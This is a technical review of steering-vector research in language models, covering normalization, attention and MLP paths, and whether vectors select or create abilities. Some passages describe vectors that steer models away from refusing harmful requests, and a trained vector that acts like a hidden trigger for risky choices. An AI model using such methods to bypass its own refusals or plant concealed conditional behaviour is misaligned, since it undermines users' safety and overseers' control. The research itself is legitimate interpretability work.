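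A vector scaled in this way is no longer a bias term, because its length depends on the prompt. Using it is a form of adaptive steering, which adjusts the intervention to the input. If the resulting behaviour also depends on the prompt, part of that dependence may come from the scaling, so the result is weaker evidence about what a constant vector can do.

### Evidence from trained vectors and from models without normalization

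Training does not always find a vector that remains effective after normalization. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that, with greedy decoding, vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached average accuracies of 31.4% and 33.4%, compared with 37.1% at layer 22 and 40.8% at layer 25. To locate the problem, the researchers trained more vectors at each step between the MLPs of layers 24 and 25. Accuracy largely recovered when they added the vector after layer 25's input normalization instead of before it.

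They conclude that this normalization limits the vector's effect, but they do not explain why. The residual stream may have an unusually large norm there, or γ may be small in the directions that matter. The comparison also changes the vector's route, because a vector added after the input normalization enters only layer 25's attention, whereas one added before it also stays in the residual stream. The scores are averages over benchmarks, so they don't show whether the loss differs between prompts.

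Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from four GPT-2 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They divided each activation by a fixed average instead of its own standard deviation. Removing every normalization at once breaks the model, so they removed them one at a time and fine-tuned in between. Cross-entropy on filtered web text was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than in the best version that kept normalization. GPT-2 can predict text nearly as well when each layer scales an added vector by the same amount on every prompt.

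They then measured how much the final normalization affects a component's direct effect on the logits. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they removed the head's output from the last residual stream, once letting the normalization's scale adjust and once keeping it frozen. With the scale frozen, the result was off by 49% of the average effect. The error was 58% in a model that was fine-tuned but kept its normalization, and zero in the model without normalization.

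Subtracting a head's output is the same operation as adding a vector, so an analysis of steering that freezes the final scale could be just as inaccurate. But the figure may overstate the problem for log-odds, because it is for the logit of a single token. A change in scale can move many logits together, and this shared movement partly cancels when we compare two tokens.

Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to make a first-order estimate of how replacing an internal activation would change the output. Removing normalization did not make these estimates significantly more accurate, which suggests that most of their error comes from attention and the MLPs.

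The same models would allow a direct test of steering. At any given strength, a vector added after the last layer of a model without normalization must shift the logits by the same amount on every prompt. For a vector added earlier, one could compare how much the change in log-odds varies between prompts in these models and in a fine-tuned GPT-2 that kept its normalization. If the variation were about the same in both, normalization would explain little of the prompt-dependent remainder.

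## Which path carries the effect: evidence from freezing and patching

If a steering vector works by changing attention patterns, it should stop working when we freeze those patterns. If it works through the MLPs, it should still work with the patterns frozen but fail when the MLPs no longer receive it. In tests of a refusal vector and of vectors for mathematical reasoning, changes in the attention patterns mattered little. But in the trigger experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the behaviour disappeared without the vector's effect on the queries.

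### How to freeze a path

To freeze the attention patterns, an experimenter runs the model twice on the same text. The first run has no steering, and the experimenter stores every head's attention weights. In the second run, the experimenter adds the vector but overwrites the attention weights with the stored ones. The vector can still change the values, the MLP outputs and the logits, but it can't change how strongly one position attends to another. If the model is generating an answer, the experimenter repeats both runs for every new token.

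The same procedure works for the value path, with stored values in place of stored attention weights. This intervention is broad because a late layer computes its values from a residual stream that already contains the outputs of earlier steered heads and MLPs. Restoring the unsteered values therefore removes the influence of those outputs as well as the vector's own. A narrower test subtracts the vector only from the input to each head's value projection, which removes the vector's direct contribution and leaves the indirect ones. One can also subtract the vector from the MLPs' input.

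The losses from these tests don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a head's values carry the vector to an MLP, which then makes refusal more likely. Blocking either step removes the whole effect, so the two losses add up to 200%. If two paths are each strong enough to produce the full effect alone, blocking only one of them doesn't reduce the effect.

Counting how often a behaviour occurs can also hide a partial loss of the vector's effect. Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at −3 and the vector raises them by 8, to 5. If freezing a path removes a third of this increase, the log-odds still reach 2.3, and a model that always picks its most likely token still refuses.

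A vector that works with frozen attention patterns doesn't need to redirect attention, but its effect may still depend on the prompt, because the frozen patterns differ between prompts. For example, suppose the vector is present at every position, and an MLP at a trigger token responds to the combination of trigger and vector by writing "risk" into the residual stream there. A head that already attends to the trigger would carry this to the last token, and the model would take risks only after the trigger, without any change in attention weights.

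### Refusal steering

*What Drives Representation Steering?*, by Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, runs four of these tests on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The researchers applied a contrastive refusal vector at one layer per model and at every token of the prompt and answer. They steered towards refusal on 100 harmless requests and away from it on 100 harmful ones. The table shows how many percentage points each test removed from the vector's effect, first for steering towards refusal, then for steering away from it.

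| What they froze or removed | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 3, 6 | 11, 15 | 5, 13 | 8.83 |
| All changes to the values | 57, 74 | 96, 60 | 47, 50 | 64 |
| The vector's direct contribution to the values | 35, 60 | 86, 38 | 17, 46 | 47 |
| The vector's direct input to the MLPs | 29, 23 | 50, 76 | 60, 33 | 45.17 |

The full vector changed the refusal rate by 79 to 99 points, depending on the model and direction. The average losses are about 10%, 72%, 53% and 51% of that effect.

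Freezing the attention patterns reduced the steering effect least in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that this vector mostly works without redirecting attention. The order of the other paths is less clear. Removing the direct MLP input reduced the effect more than freezing all the values did in Llama when steering away from refusal, and in Qwen when steering towards it. The averages of 64 and 45 are also hard to compare, because freezing the values removes indirect effects and the MLP test does not. It is fairer to compare the two direct contributions, which are about equally important.

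The MLPs clearly matter, but none of the four tests holds their gates at their unsteered values. The MLPs could be passing on much the same shift for every prompt, or the vector could be pushing different neurons across their thresholds on different prompts.

The procedure also leaves the effect of earlier words in place. At each step, the unsteered run receives as input the text the steered run has generated so far. Once an answer has begun with a refusal, even the unsteered model will tend to continue it, with attention patterns that suit a refusal. The small drop in the steering effect under freezing is therefore mainly evidence about how answers begin.

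With RMSNorm included, Cheng and colleagues write the vector's direct contribution through a head's values at position i as

α cᵢ W_OV (γ ⊙ s), where cᵢ = Σⱼ ãᵢⱼ / RMS(hⱼ + αs)

where RMS is the root mean square. This is the normalized value shift again, separated into a direction that depends only on the steering vector and the model's weights, and a size cᵢ that depends on the prompt. Models such as Gemma 2 normalize the output of attention once more, which changes the size again.

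Subtracting this term causes a loss of 47 points, which is 73% of the 64-point loss from freezing all the values. So a large part of the refusal vector's effect begins with attention heads adding nearly the same thing on every prompt, regardless of which tokens they attend to. Later MLPs process what the heads add, so the result can still vary with the prompt.

The heads can also convert the vector into a form that the output matrix maps more directly to related tokens. For one trained vector in Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the vector by the output matrix gave unrelated tokens such as "disambiguazione". Multiplying the term that a head in layer 16 produced from that vector by the same matrix gave "prohibition" and "forbidding". Another head, in layer 17, opposed the steering, and its term matched words about harm only after the researchers reversed its sign.

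A separate analysis points to the same paths. Cheng and colleagues estimated the importance of each connection between two components from gradients averaged over ten steps between the unsteered and steered activations. Few of the most important connections lead to queries or keys, although between 69% and 81% of all the connections they considered do.

| Where the most important connections lead | Gemma 2 2B (top 100) | Llama 3.2 3B (top 1,000) | Qwen 3 8B (top 1,500) |
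|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 0% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Values | 16% | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| MLPs | 50% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Output matrix | 34% | 7.8% | 14.2% |

About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the vector's effect on the logits, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. In Gemma and Llama, vectors trained by two other methods relied on mostly the same connections, even though the cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. The values and MLPs are therefore probably important for other kinds of vectors as well as contrastive ones, although the freezing tests used only contrastive vectors. All the experiments concern refusal, which may be unusually easy to produce with a general push.

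### A vector with one layer left

Every path is easier to follow when the vector is added just before the last layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* traces these paths for vectors that improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It. The researchers took the vector trained for the output of the second-to-last layer and added it at later points instead. Adding it after the last layer's attention bypasses only that attention, while adding it after the whole layer also bypasses the MLP.

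In Qwen, bypassing the whole layer left an effect similar to that of a vector trained for the last layer. Bypassing only attention preserved more than half of the original vector's gain. The two versions differ only in whether the last MLP receives the vector, so comparing them shows what the MLP adds. The researchers conclude that the MLP is the main contributor within the layer.

The rest of the gain depends on attention, but apparently not on a change in the attention weights. The researchers inserted the vector into the query, key or value projection of one head at a time. No single query or key projection made much difference, but one head's value projection recovered the full gain. If we ignore normalization, that head adds the same vector whatever its attention weights are, so adding a fixed vector just before the MLP would have the same effect. A new vector they trained for this position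 did about as well as the original, reaching 38.8% accuracy.

The results for Llama are less clear. The whole gain was only about 8 points, and bypassing attention preserved about 70% of it. No single projection or whole head recovered the remaining 2.5 points or so. Several heads may have to act together, which tests of one head at a time cannot detect.

In Llama, a vector trained to be added after the last layer's attention also did about as well as the original (19.9% compared with 20.1%). A vector can therefore reach similar accuracy without acting through that attention. The original vector may still act through it, since training at the new position could have found a different solution.

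A vector from an earlier layer passes through far more computation. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector from layer 10 that makes a reasoning model backtrack, using words such as "Wait". Multiplying this vector by the output matrix does not favour such words. Vectors from later layers do favour them when multiplied by the same matrix, but are less effective for steering. This suggests that the layers after layer 10 turn the vector into the behaviour, and that directly making those words more likely is less effective. The result doesn't show how much attention and the MLPs each contribute.

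*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) follows an effect in finer detail, through individual features, which are patterns of activation with a recognizable role. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" at layer 37 and traced how the model came to report that it had detected one. The path ran from a feature for food and meals to one for tokens that come before an affirmative answer. It included a feature in layer 45 that the researchers call a gate (not the gate of an MLP neuron). Adding a second vector, a learned bias, reduced this feature's activity. They found the same patterns for all 28 concepts they tested. A constant vector can thus change how later layers process other information, which a total for "the MLPs" would not show.

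### How constant the shift stays

Knowing the path does not tell us how much the effect varies between prompts. For that, we can calculate what share of the effect is constant. If D(x) is the vector's effect on prompt x, define

C = ‖mean of D(x)‖² / mean of ‖D(x)‖²

The denominator is the squared length of the mean effect plus the average squared length of the prompt-dependent remainder. C is therefore 1 if the effect is the same on every prompt, and 1 − C is the remainder's share of that sum. We can calculate C for the change in log-odds, in the logits or in the residual stream at a later layer.

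For example, if the vector raises the log-odds by 2 on every prompt, C is 1. If it raises them by 4 on half the prompts and leaves the other half unchanged, C is 4/8, or 0.5. In the numerical example where a trigger attracts attention, steering raised the log-odds of the risky answer by 1.54 with the trigger and lowered them by 1 without it. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, C is about 0.04.

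In a closely related measurement, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* added a vector at one layer and recorded the resulting change in the residual stream at each later layer. It then took the cosine between the change at each token and the average change over the dataset. In Qwen, this cosine averaged at least 0.8 at the next layer, declined in the following layers, and rose again near the output. According to the paper, it always stayed above 0.3, though the raw figures include a few values of 0.29. Llama showed a similar pattern, with a lowest value of 0.74 at the next layer and 0.24 overall.

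If the change had the same length at every token, C would equal the square of this average cosine. The table gives the cosines for four of the vectors, with C in brackets.

| Vector added at | Next layer | Lowest point | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 0 | 0.96 (92%) | 0.31 (10%) | 0.57 (32%) |
| Qwen, layer 5 | 0.88 (77%) | 0.32 (10%) | 0.62 (38%) |
| Llama, layer 0 | 0.84 (71%) | 0.24 (6%) | 0.57 (32%) |
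| Llama, layer 7 | 0.77 (59%) | 0.45 (20%) | 0.56 (31%) |

The paper concludes that the shifts remain clustered around a common direction. They are more clustered than random directions would be, but a cosine of 0.3 means that about 90% of their squared length varies from token to token. The constant-bias picture therefore describes these early vectors well for a layer or two, badly in later layers, and somewhat better again at the output.

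By contrast, Qwen's second-to-last vector has a cosine of 0.92 after the last layer, which corresponds to a constant share of about 85%. This vector depends largely on an MLP, so an effect can pass through an MLP and still be nearly the same everywhere.

The average shift after the last layer also depends little on where the vector is added, unless it is added at the last layer itself. In Qwen, vectors added at any two earlier layers produce average shifts with a cosine of at least 0.75, but the cosine between these shifts and the last-layer vector is only about 0.21. The earlier vectors thus produce a similar average effect on the output through different paths.

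These figures are only a rough guide to C. Cosines ignore differences in length. For example, two shifts in the same direction with lengths 1 and 3 each have a cosine of 1 with their average, but C is 0.8. The measurements also include variation between tokens of the same text, not just between prompts. Squared length gives every direction in the residual stream equal weight, although many of them may hardly affect the answer, so a vector with a constant share of one third in the last residual stream could have a much higher or lower share in the relevant log-odds.

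### Why the queries mattered for the trigger

The trigger experiment differs from the refusal and reasoning experiments in several ways. No experiment varies only one of these, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The results may disagree partly because the vectors are added at different positions. The refusal and reasoning vectors are added at every position, so MLPs at earlier tokens can respond to them, and heads that already read those tokens can carry the result to later ones. The trigger vector is added only at the last token, so it has to redirect attention to get information about the trigger, unless the base model has already brought that information there. One test would be to train the trigger vector to act at every position and then restore the unsteered attention patterns. If the behaviour survived, position would explain much of the disagreement.

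The tasks also differ. The refusal vector has to push the model the same way on every prompt in a set, which a constant push can do, while the trigger vector has to produce opposite choices depending on the prompt. Attention seems more likely to matter when a behaviour requires selecting something from the input. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026), which studies models that process sound, may be an example. It builds a vector from two instructions for the same recording, one to focus on its meaningful part and one to focus on all of it, and reports that the vector redirects attention over time. Researchers would have to freeze the attention patterns to show that the answers depend on this redirection.

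Wang and colleagues also trained a vector that makes Gemma 3 12B choose consistently between risky and safe options without a trigger, and they add it at the same token position as the trigger vector. Restoring the base model's queries for this vector too would help show why the queries matter. If its effect also disappeared, the model might need the queries just to find the right option, and the original result would be weak evidence about the trigger. If the effect survived, the queries would more likely matter because of the trigger.

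The experiments also measure different parts of the effect. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are −2 on every prompt, and the vector raises them by 3 on half the prompts and by 7 on the other half. If freezing the attention patterns changed both increases to 5, the prompt-dependent remainder would be gone, but the model would still refuse every time. Judged by the refusal rate alone, attention would appear to have no role. The importance scores have a similar weakness, because Cheng and colleagues average them over prompts and positions. If a connection to a query makes refusal more likely on some prompts and less likely on others, its score can be near zero.

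A constant shift towards risk cannot solve the trigger task, so high accuracy there requires a large remainder. The refusal results are mostly evidence about the path of the average effect, and the trigger results about the path of the remainder, so both can be right. This difference seems the most important of the three for explaining prompt dependence, but it doesn't rule out the other two.

### Measuring the constant share with a path frozen

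To separate the two parts, one could measure C before and after freezing each path. The experimenter would choose two fixed tokens, such as the first tokens of a refusal and of a normal answer, and record how much the vector changes their log-odds on each prompt. The steered and unsteered runs must use the same text, or differences in wording would count as differences in the vector's effect. The experimenter must also report the mean effect and the size of the remainder separately, because C stays the same if freezing halves both.

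In the refusal example, the effects of 3 and 7 give a C of 25/29, or 0.86. Freezing attention raises C to 1 and leaves the mean at 5. We would conclude that changes in attention make the vector's effect vary between prompts but contribute nothing to its average. We could not have learned this from the refusal rate. If the mean fell and the remainder stayed the same, we would conclude that changes in attention contribute to the average effect but not to its variation between prompts.

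The trigger example shows a more extreme change. If we freeze the attention of the head that reads the trigger, the head's extra contribution disappears, and the vector lowers the log-odds of the risky answer by 1 with or without the trigger. C rises from 0.04 to 1. The change in attention therefore produced all of the prompt dependence.

If neurons at the last token combined the vector with trigger information already there and wrote their output straight to the logits, freezing attention would leave C low, but holding the MLP gates at their unsteered values would raise it. If the neurons instead acted through later queries, both interventions would raise C, and we would have to freeze the layers one at a time to see which change came first.

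Even if the true mean effect is zero, random variation across n prompts gives an estimated C of about 1/n, which is negligible with 500 prompts but not with ten. Similar prompts also give a higher C than varied ones, so values from different experiments are comparable only if the experiments use comparable sets of prompts.

Some prompt dependence could remain even with the attention patterns, MLP gates and normalization scales all frozen at their unsteered values. In a gated model, the vector's effect on prompt x would then be exactly A(x)αs, where the matrix A(x) is determined by those frozen values. If C were still low, differences in A(x) between prompts would be enough to vary the vector's effect, even if the vector did not redirect attention or switch on any neurons.

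## How much conditional behaviour one vector can produce

A frozen model can respond differently to the same vector on every prompt, but there may not be a suitable vector for every behaviour. Fine-tuning can change how a layer responds to its input, while a vector adds the same numbers whatever the input is, so the model's existing weights have to produce all the variation in its effect. A first step in finding the limits of this is to ask how many different functions a network can compute if we change only its biases.

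### A theorem about learning only the biases

If the network is wide enough, it can compute almost any function this way. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, study a network with one hidden layer, which computes

y(x) = Σᵢ Aᵢ φ(Bᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where Bᵢ contains the incoming weights of neuron i and Aᵢ its outgoing weights. They draw all the weights at random from a fixed interval and never change them. They train only the biases bᵢ, one for each hidden neuron.

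Their main theorem covers every continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any error ε and probability δ above zero, there is a width at which, with probability 1 − δ, some choice of biases brings the random network within ε of the function at every input. The theorem requires the activation function φ to be zero below some threshold, as the ReLU is.

The proof starts from the classical result that a network can approximate any such function if we choose its weights as well as its biases. Suppose a network with 100 neurons is accurate enough. In a very wide random layer, some neurons will by chance have almost the same weights as those 100. We can then choose biases that switch off all the other neurons by keeping them below their thresholds on every input, which leaves a close copy of the 100-neuron network.

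This can require an enormous number of neurons. If a neuron has three weights, and each must fall within a window that covers 1% of the interval, only one random neuron in a million will match. Williams and colleagues say the proof overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude, and they use it only to show that some finite width is enough.

Their experiments needed far fewer neurons. They gave one network 32,000 hidden neurons with fixed random weights and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image tasks. The tasks were to recognize handwritten digits, clothing, and characters from five other scripts. On most tasks, the network was about as accurate as a fully trained network of the same size, although it had 32,000 trained parameters per task instead of about 25 million. It was significantly worse only on the Japanese characters.

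The biases seem to work partly by switching neurons off, as in the proof. Neurons whose output varied more on a task's images tended to have a higher bias for that task. In another test, Williams and colleagues replaced the biases with masks, which can only keep a neuron or remove it. On handwritten digits, a network of 10,000 neurons reached 91.9% accuracy with masks and 93.4% with biases.

The fixed weights still limit what the biases can do. Training only the biases of recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in as input, failed to produce a certain oscillation when the random weights were too small. Networks with trainable weights and the same number of trained parameters did not have this problem.

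### Why the theorem does not apply to steering vectors

A steering vector changes the biases of many neurons at once, but it can't change each one independently. Suppose a residual stream has two entries and feeds three neurons with incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any vector we add changes the third neuron's pre-activation by the sum of the changes in the other two, so no vector can switch off the third neuron and leave the first two as they were. The proof depends on being able to switch off some neurons without affecting others in this way.

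In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 entries and each MLP has 14,336 gated neurons, so a vector can shift at most 4,096 of the gates independently. Those shifts determine the shifts of the other 10,240 gates and of the factors that the gates multiply. In the image experiment, the counterpart of a steering vector would be a fixed pattern added to the 784 pixels of every image, in place of 32,000 separate biases.

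Counting also gives an upper limit on what one vector can do. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can take at most 2^65,536 values. There are 2^N ways to assign "yes" or "no" to N prompts. If N is larger than 65,536, there are more assignments than vectors, so no vector at a given layer and position can produce some of them. The real limit is probably much lower, because many different vectors produce the same answers.

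Unlike the networks in the theorem, a language model doesn't have random weights. It may already have learned the computation we want during training, in which case a vector would only need to change a few neurons or attention scores to bring it into use. So we can't use the theorem to determine what a steering vector can do in a trained model, and have to look at experiments.

### When fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector everywhere

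Fine-tuning can make changes that depend on the input, but if it doesn't, a constant vector might work just as well. Wang and colleagues tested this with rank-64 LoRA adapters on Gemma 3 12B. Such an adapter can add a different vector from a 64-dimensional space at every token.

They used tasks in which the model has to draw a conclusion that no training example states. In one, they trained the model to always pick the risky option (or always the safe one) and then asked it about its attitude to risk. In another, they trained it on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and then asked which city this was. In a third, they trained it on inputs and outputs of a numerical function, such as 3x + 2, that had a random six-letter name, and then asked it to describe the function.

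Wang and colleagues trained adapters on the MLP output of a single layer and recorded the vector that each adapter added at 40 tokens. Half the tokens came from a training example and half from an unrelated text about the Battle of Trafalgar. For almost every pair of tokens, the absolute value of the cosine between the two vectors was close to 1, so the adapters in effect used only one of the 64 directions available to them.

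This does not show that the adapters add a constant, because an adapter that uses a single direction b adds c(u)b, where the number c(u) can depend on the input u. If c(u) were 1 when a trigger is present and −1 when it is absent, the sign of the added vector would depend entirely on the trigger, but the absolute cosine would be 1 for every pair. The constant share C would be zero if both cases were equally common. Wang and colleagues also left the trigger task out of this measurement, although a change of sign would matter most in that task.

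Better evidence comes from replacing the adapter with a fixed vector. The researchers extracted the adapter's direction and scaled it to its average size over 20 tokens. On the function 3x + 2, these vectors matched the adapter when added in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalized less well overall. Vectors that Wang and colleagues trained directly did at least as well as the adapters on every task except the trigger task, where models with either one did badly when asked whether they had a trigger.

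The city and function tasks are weaker evidence than the risk task, where the vector is present at the last token of every prompt. In the city and function tasks, the researchers added the vector only at the codename's tokens, so they, rather than the model, decided which prompts it affected. For the function 3x + 2, the best layer was layer 2, and adding a vector to a name that early is much like giving the name a new meaning and letting the rest of the model process it as usual.

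Another way to make "City 12345" stand for London is to add the average activation at "London" and subtract the activation at the codename. This worked well in early layers. In the comparisons that Wang and colleagues show, which are for functions, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with vectors built this way. They also had fairly low similarity with each other when training started from different random seeds. Quite different constant vectors can therefore lead a model to the same conclusion.

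Adapters on all layers had much more freedom, but they performed poorly on the city and function tests. The researchers suspect that single-layer adapters do better because they overfit less. Since these particular tasks don't benefit from the additional freedom, the results don't show that a vector can do everything LoRA can.

### Mathematical reasoning with one vector per layer

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems is a harder test, because full training produces long answers that differ from problem to problem. Sinii and colleagues found that models with one trained vector per layer scored within a point of full training, or slightly above it, in every case they tried except the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks for every model except Qwen2.5-14B.

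| Model | Original | Vectors only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% |

Part of the rise from 0.3% to 23.2% probably comes from the format rather than a new ability. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular template, so a model that rarely uses the template scores close to zero even if it can solve the problem.

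The vectors may also need to change less about the model's behaviour than the variety of problems suggests. Writing out the steps, checking them and giving the answer in the right format are useful on nearly every problem, so a constant vector that encourages these habits could help on all of them. The frozen model still has to work out each step from the problem. If so, full training mostly made changes that suit all the problems, which a constant vector is well suited to reproduce.

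One vector for a whole model is more limited than one per layer. In the 14-billion-parameter model, Sinii and colleagues trained one vector for each of the 48 layers, each with 5,120 numbers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that no vector at a single layer matched the full set when the model sampled its answers, but several did under greedy decoding. The paper suggests that a single vector can shift the model's predictions in the right direction but can't concentrate probability enough to keep the model from sampling unlikely tokens.

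The Llama base model is the only case in the table where full training clearly outperformed the vectors. The model may have lacked something that full training could add and the vectors could not. The instruct version showed no such gap, perhaps because its earlier fine-tuning had already added what was missing. But this is only one model, and the vectors may have been harder to train on it.

If the vectors use directions that already have a meaning in the model, they should also work in closely related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested this by moving sets of vectors between models with the same architecture. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruct version 94% of the gain that its own vectors gave. For Llama, the figure was 74% from base to instruct, but only 28% from instruct to base. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. Related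 models evidently share some of what the vectors use, but a good deal depends on each model's particular weights.

### A vector that helps a model report other vectors

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a constant vector whose effect has to depend on something inside the model. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. When they added the concept vector at layer 37, the original model reported an injected thought in 39% of trials at a strength of 4 and in 10.8% at a strength of 2. It never reported an injected thought when they added no concept vector.

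The researchers then trained a second vector, a bias added to the MLP output of one layer on every prompt. For each of 400 concepts, the training data had ten trials with the concept injected and ten without. The target answer named the concept if it had been injected and otherwise denied any injected thought. They tested the trained vector on 100 other concepts.

The best bias, at layer 29, raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points, so the rate without it was at most 25.3% in this test. The rate of false reports stayed at 0%. The share of trials in which the model detected the concept and named it correctly rose by 54.7 points.

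A constant shift in log-odds towards "yes" could explain the detection result without causing many false reports, if the original model already separated cases where a concept is present from cases where it is absent well enough. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are −3 when a concept is present and −14 when it is absent. Adding 7 raises them to 4 and −7, so the model reports a present concept 98% of the time and makes a false report less than 0.1% of the time. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers found a direction that favours "YES" when they projected the bias through the output matrix at layers 33 to 36.

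A shift towards "yes" can't explain another result. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, as "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the bias still raised the rate of naming the right concept by 21.9 percentage points, even though the "yes" was already there. The bias may strengthen the computation that identifies the concept, or it may just make the form of answer used in training more likely.

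Because the bias acts on every prompt, it also affected tasks it was not trained on. In one test, the model's written reasoning had to mention a hint that had changed its answer. In another, the model had to recognize that someone else had written part of its answer.

| Test | Without the bias | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint, MMLU questions | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Mentions the hint, GPQA questions | 44.6% | 19.4% |
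| Recognizes text written by someone else | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Fully complies with a jailbreak prompt | 40.2% | 42.6% |

In the first three tests, the answers also became about half as long, which the researchers attribute to the short, assertive answers in the training data. The bias had a precise conditional effect on the trained question, but it also changed the model's general style in a way that harmed other tasks. An update that depends on the input could in principle stay small on prompts unrelated to injected thoughts.

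The paper cites a study by Rivera and Africa (2026) in which LoRA fine-tuning reached up to 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct identification on new concepts, with no false reports. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a constant vector's detection rate doesn't seem much lower.

### Mappings that a single vector has failed to produce

Task vectors fail most clearly on tasks that run in two directions, such as switching the case of letters. The problem extends beyond letters to the other mixed tasks that Dong and colleagues tested on Llama 7B, although examples in the prompt also work less well on those tasks.

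| Mixed task | Ten examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 54% | 35% |
| English and Italian | 70% | 47% |
| English and Spanish | 64% | 43% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 80% | 41% |
| Present and past tense | 52% | 33% |
| Present and past perfect | 55% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |

On these seven tasks, the vector reached between 51% and 67% of the accuracy that examples gave. When the researchers tested each direction separately, the vector reached at least 84% of the accuracy that examples gave on 13 of the 14 tasks. So the greater difficulty of the mixed tasks can't fully explain the vector's lower relative accuracy, and having to choose the direction from the query seems to lower it further.

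In the prompts Dong and colleagues used, an arrow separates each input from its output. They also tried inserting a vector at every arrow instead of only at the last one, which follows the query. The additional vectors helped slightly. With four examples, Llama 13B averaged 67.2% on the mixed tasks without vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several.

A different vector might still solve the mixed tasks. Dong and colleagues took theirs from the model's activations and did not train them for those tasks. The trained trigger vector shows that one constant can produce opposite choices on different prompts. Training a vector on the mixed tasks by gradient descent would test whether a single vector can solve them. If it succeeded, the earlier failures would be due to how Dong and colleagues obtained their vectors.

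Classification allows a more direct comparison between a constant vector and changes that depend on the input. For a query x, let Δ(x) be the change that examples in the prompt make to the last residual stream. The constant that best approximates Δ(x) in mean squared error is its average over queries, and the error that remains is its variance. Kwon and colleagues fitted a matrix that can capture part of this variation, because what it adds depends on the query's residual stream.

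The difference was large when Llama 2 13B classified sentences as subjective or objective. Without examples, the model scored 49.8%. With function vectors it scored 50.0% in every run, the same score it would get on a balanced test set by giving every sentence the same answer. The matrix raised accuracy to 78.8%, close to the 82.3% the model reached with 30 examples. Over all eight benchmarks, the matrix averaged 79.5%, compared with 70.2% for the best method based on extracted vectors.

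On other tasks a constant vector does nearly as well. When Llama 3.1 8B had to sort questions by type, function vectors raised accuracy from 49.4% to 69.1%, and the matrix reached 72.9%. Kwon and colleagues fitted the matrix to reproduce the effect of the examples, using 256 further queries, but extracted the function vectors without any such fitting, so a constant vector trained for the same purpose might close part of the gap.

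With 10 examples, LoRA adapters trained for that purpose were less accurate than the matrix, but with 30 or 50 they were more accurate. A more flexible update can fit more of the variation between queries, but it needs more data to do so.

Some results that seem to favour steering come from adapters that compute what they add from the current activation. Adila and colleagues report that steering the output of each layer with such adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, with only 0.04% of the parameters. Because the added vector varies with the activation, this isn't evidence of what a constant vector can do.

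Their analysis helps show what a constant vector cannot do. Suppose a layer outputs x + WF(x), where F(x) stands for the activations of its neurons. Fine-tuning W can change how much each neuron contributes, but it leaves x unchanged. A linear adapter after the layer can rescale x and WF(x), but only together. Adila and colleagues trained both kinds of update at once, which allows x and WF(x) to be changed separately, and accuracy rose by up to 3.8% over either one alone. A constant vector changes neither contribution within that layer, so any difference in its effect between prompts has to come from later layers.

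### Selecting an ability or creating one

Many researchers conclude that a steering vector selects abilities the model already has. Sinii and colleagues say their results support the view that reasoning training mainly amplifies behaviour already in the base model. Wang and colleagues propose that the base model already represents concepts such as risk and has circuits that use them, and that both LoRA and a trained vector push activations towards these representations. They call this a "fuzzy" hypothesis.

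The introspection results support this reading, because a very different intervention brings out the same behaviour. Removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a strength of 2, although false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Two unrelated changes are unlikely to have both created the same ability, so the model probably had it already. Function vectors also work best on tasks the model can partly do without them, which fits this reading.

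But in a frozen model, everything a vector achieves uses weights that were already there, so the claim risks being true by definition. For example, changing the biases of the random network in the image experiment was enough to make it recognize handwritten digits. The network already contained suitable neurons, but nobody would say that it could already recognize digits. For the claim to mean something, we need evidence that the model has the ability without the vector, for example that it shows the ability after a suitable prompt or in some of many sampled answers.

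By this standard, the mathematics and introspection results are mostly cases of selection, since the original models solved some of the problems and detected some of the concepts. The trigger vector is harder to classify. Nothing suggests that Gemma connected those particular system prompts with risk before training, so the vector must have helped to make the connection. But if explicitly told to take risks whenever a certain phrase appears, the model would probably comply. In that case, the vector might act like such an instruction and select the general ability to follow a conditional rule.

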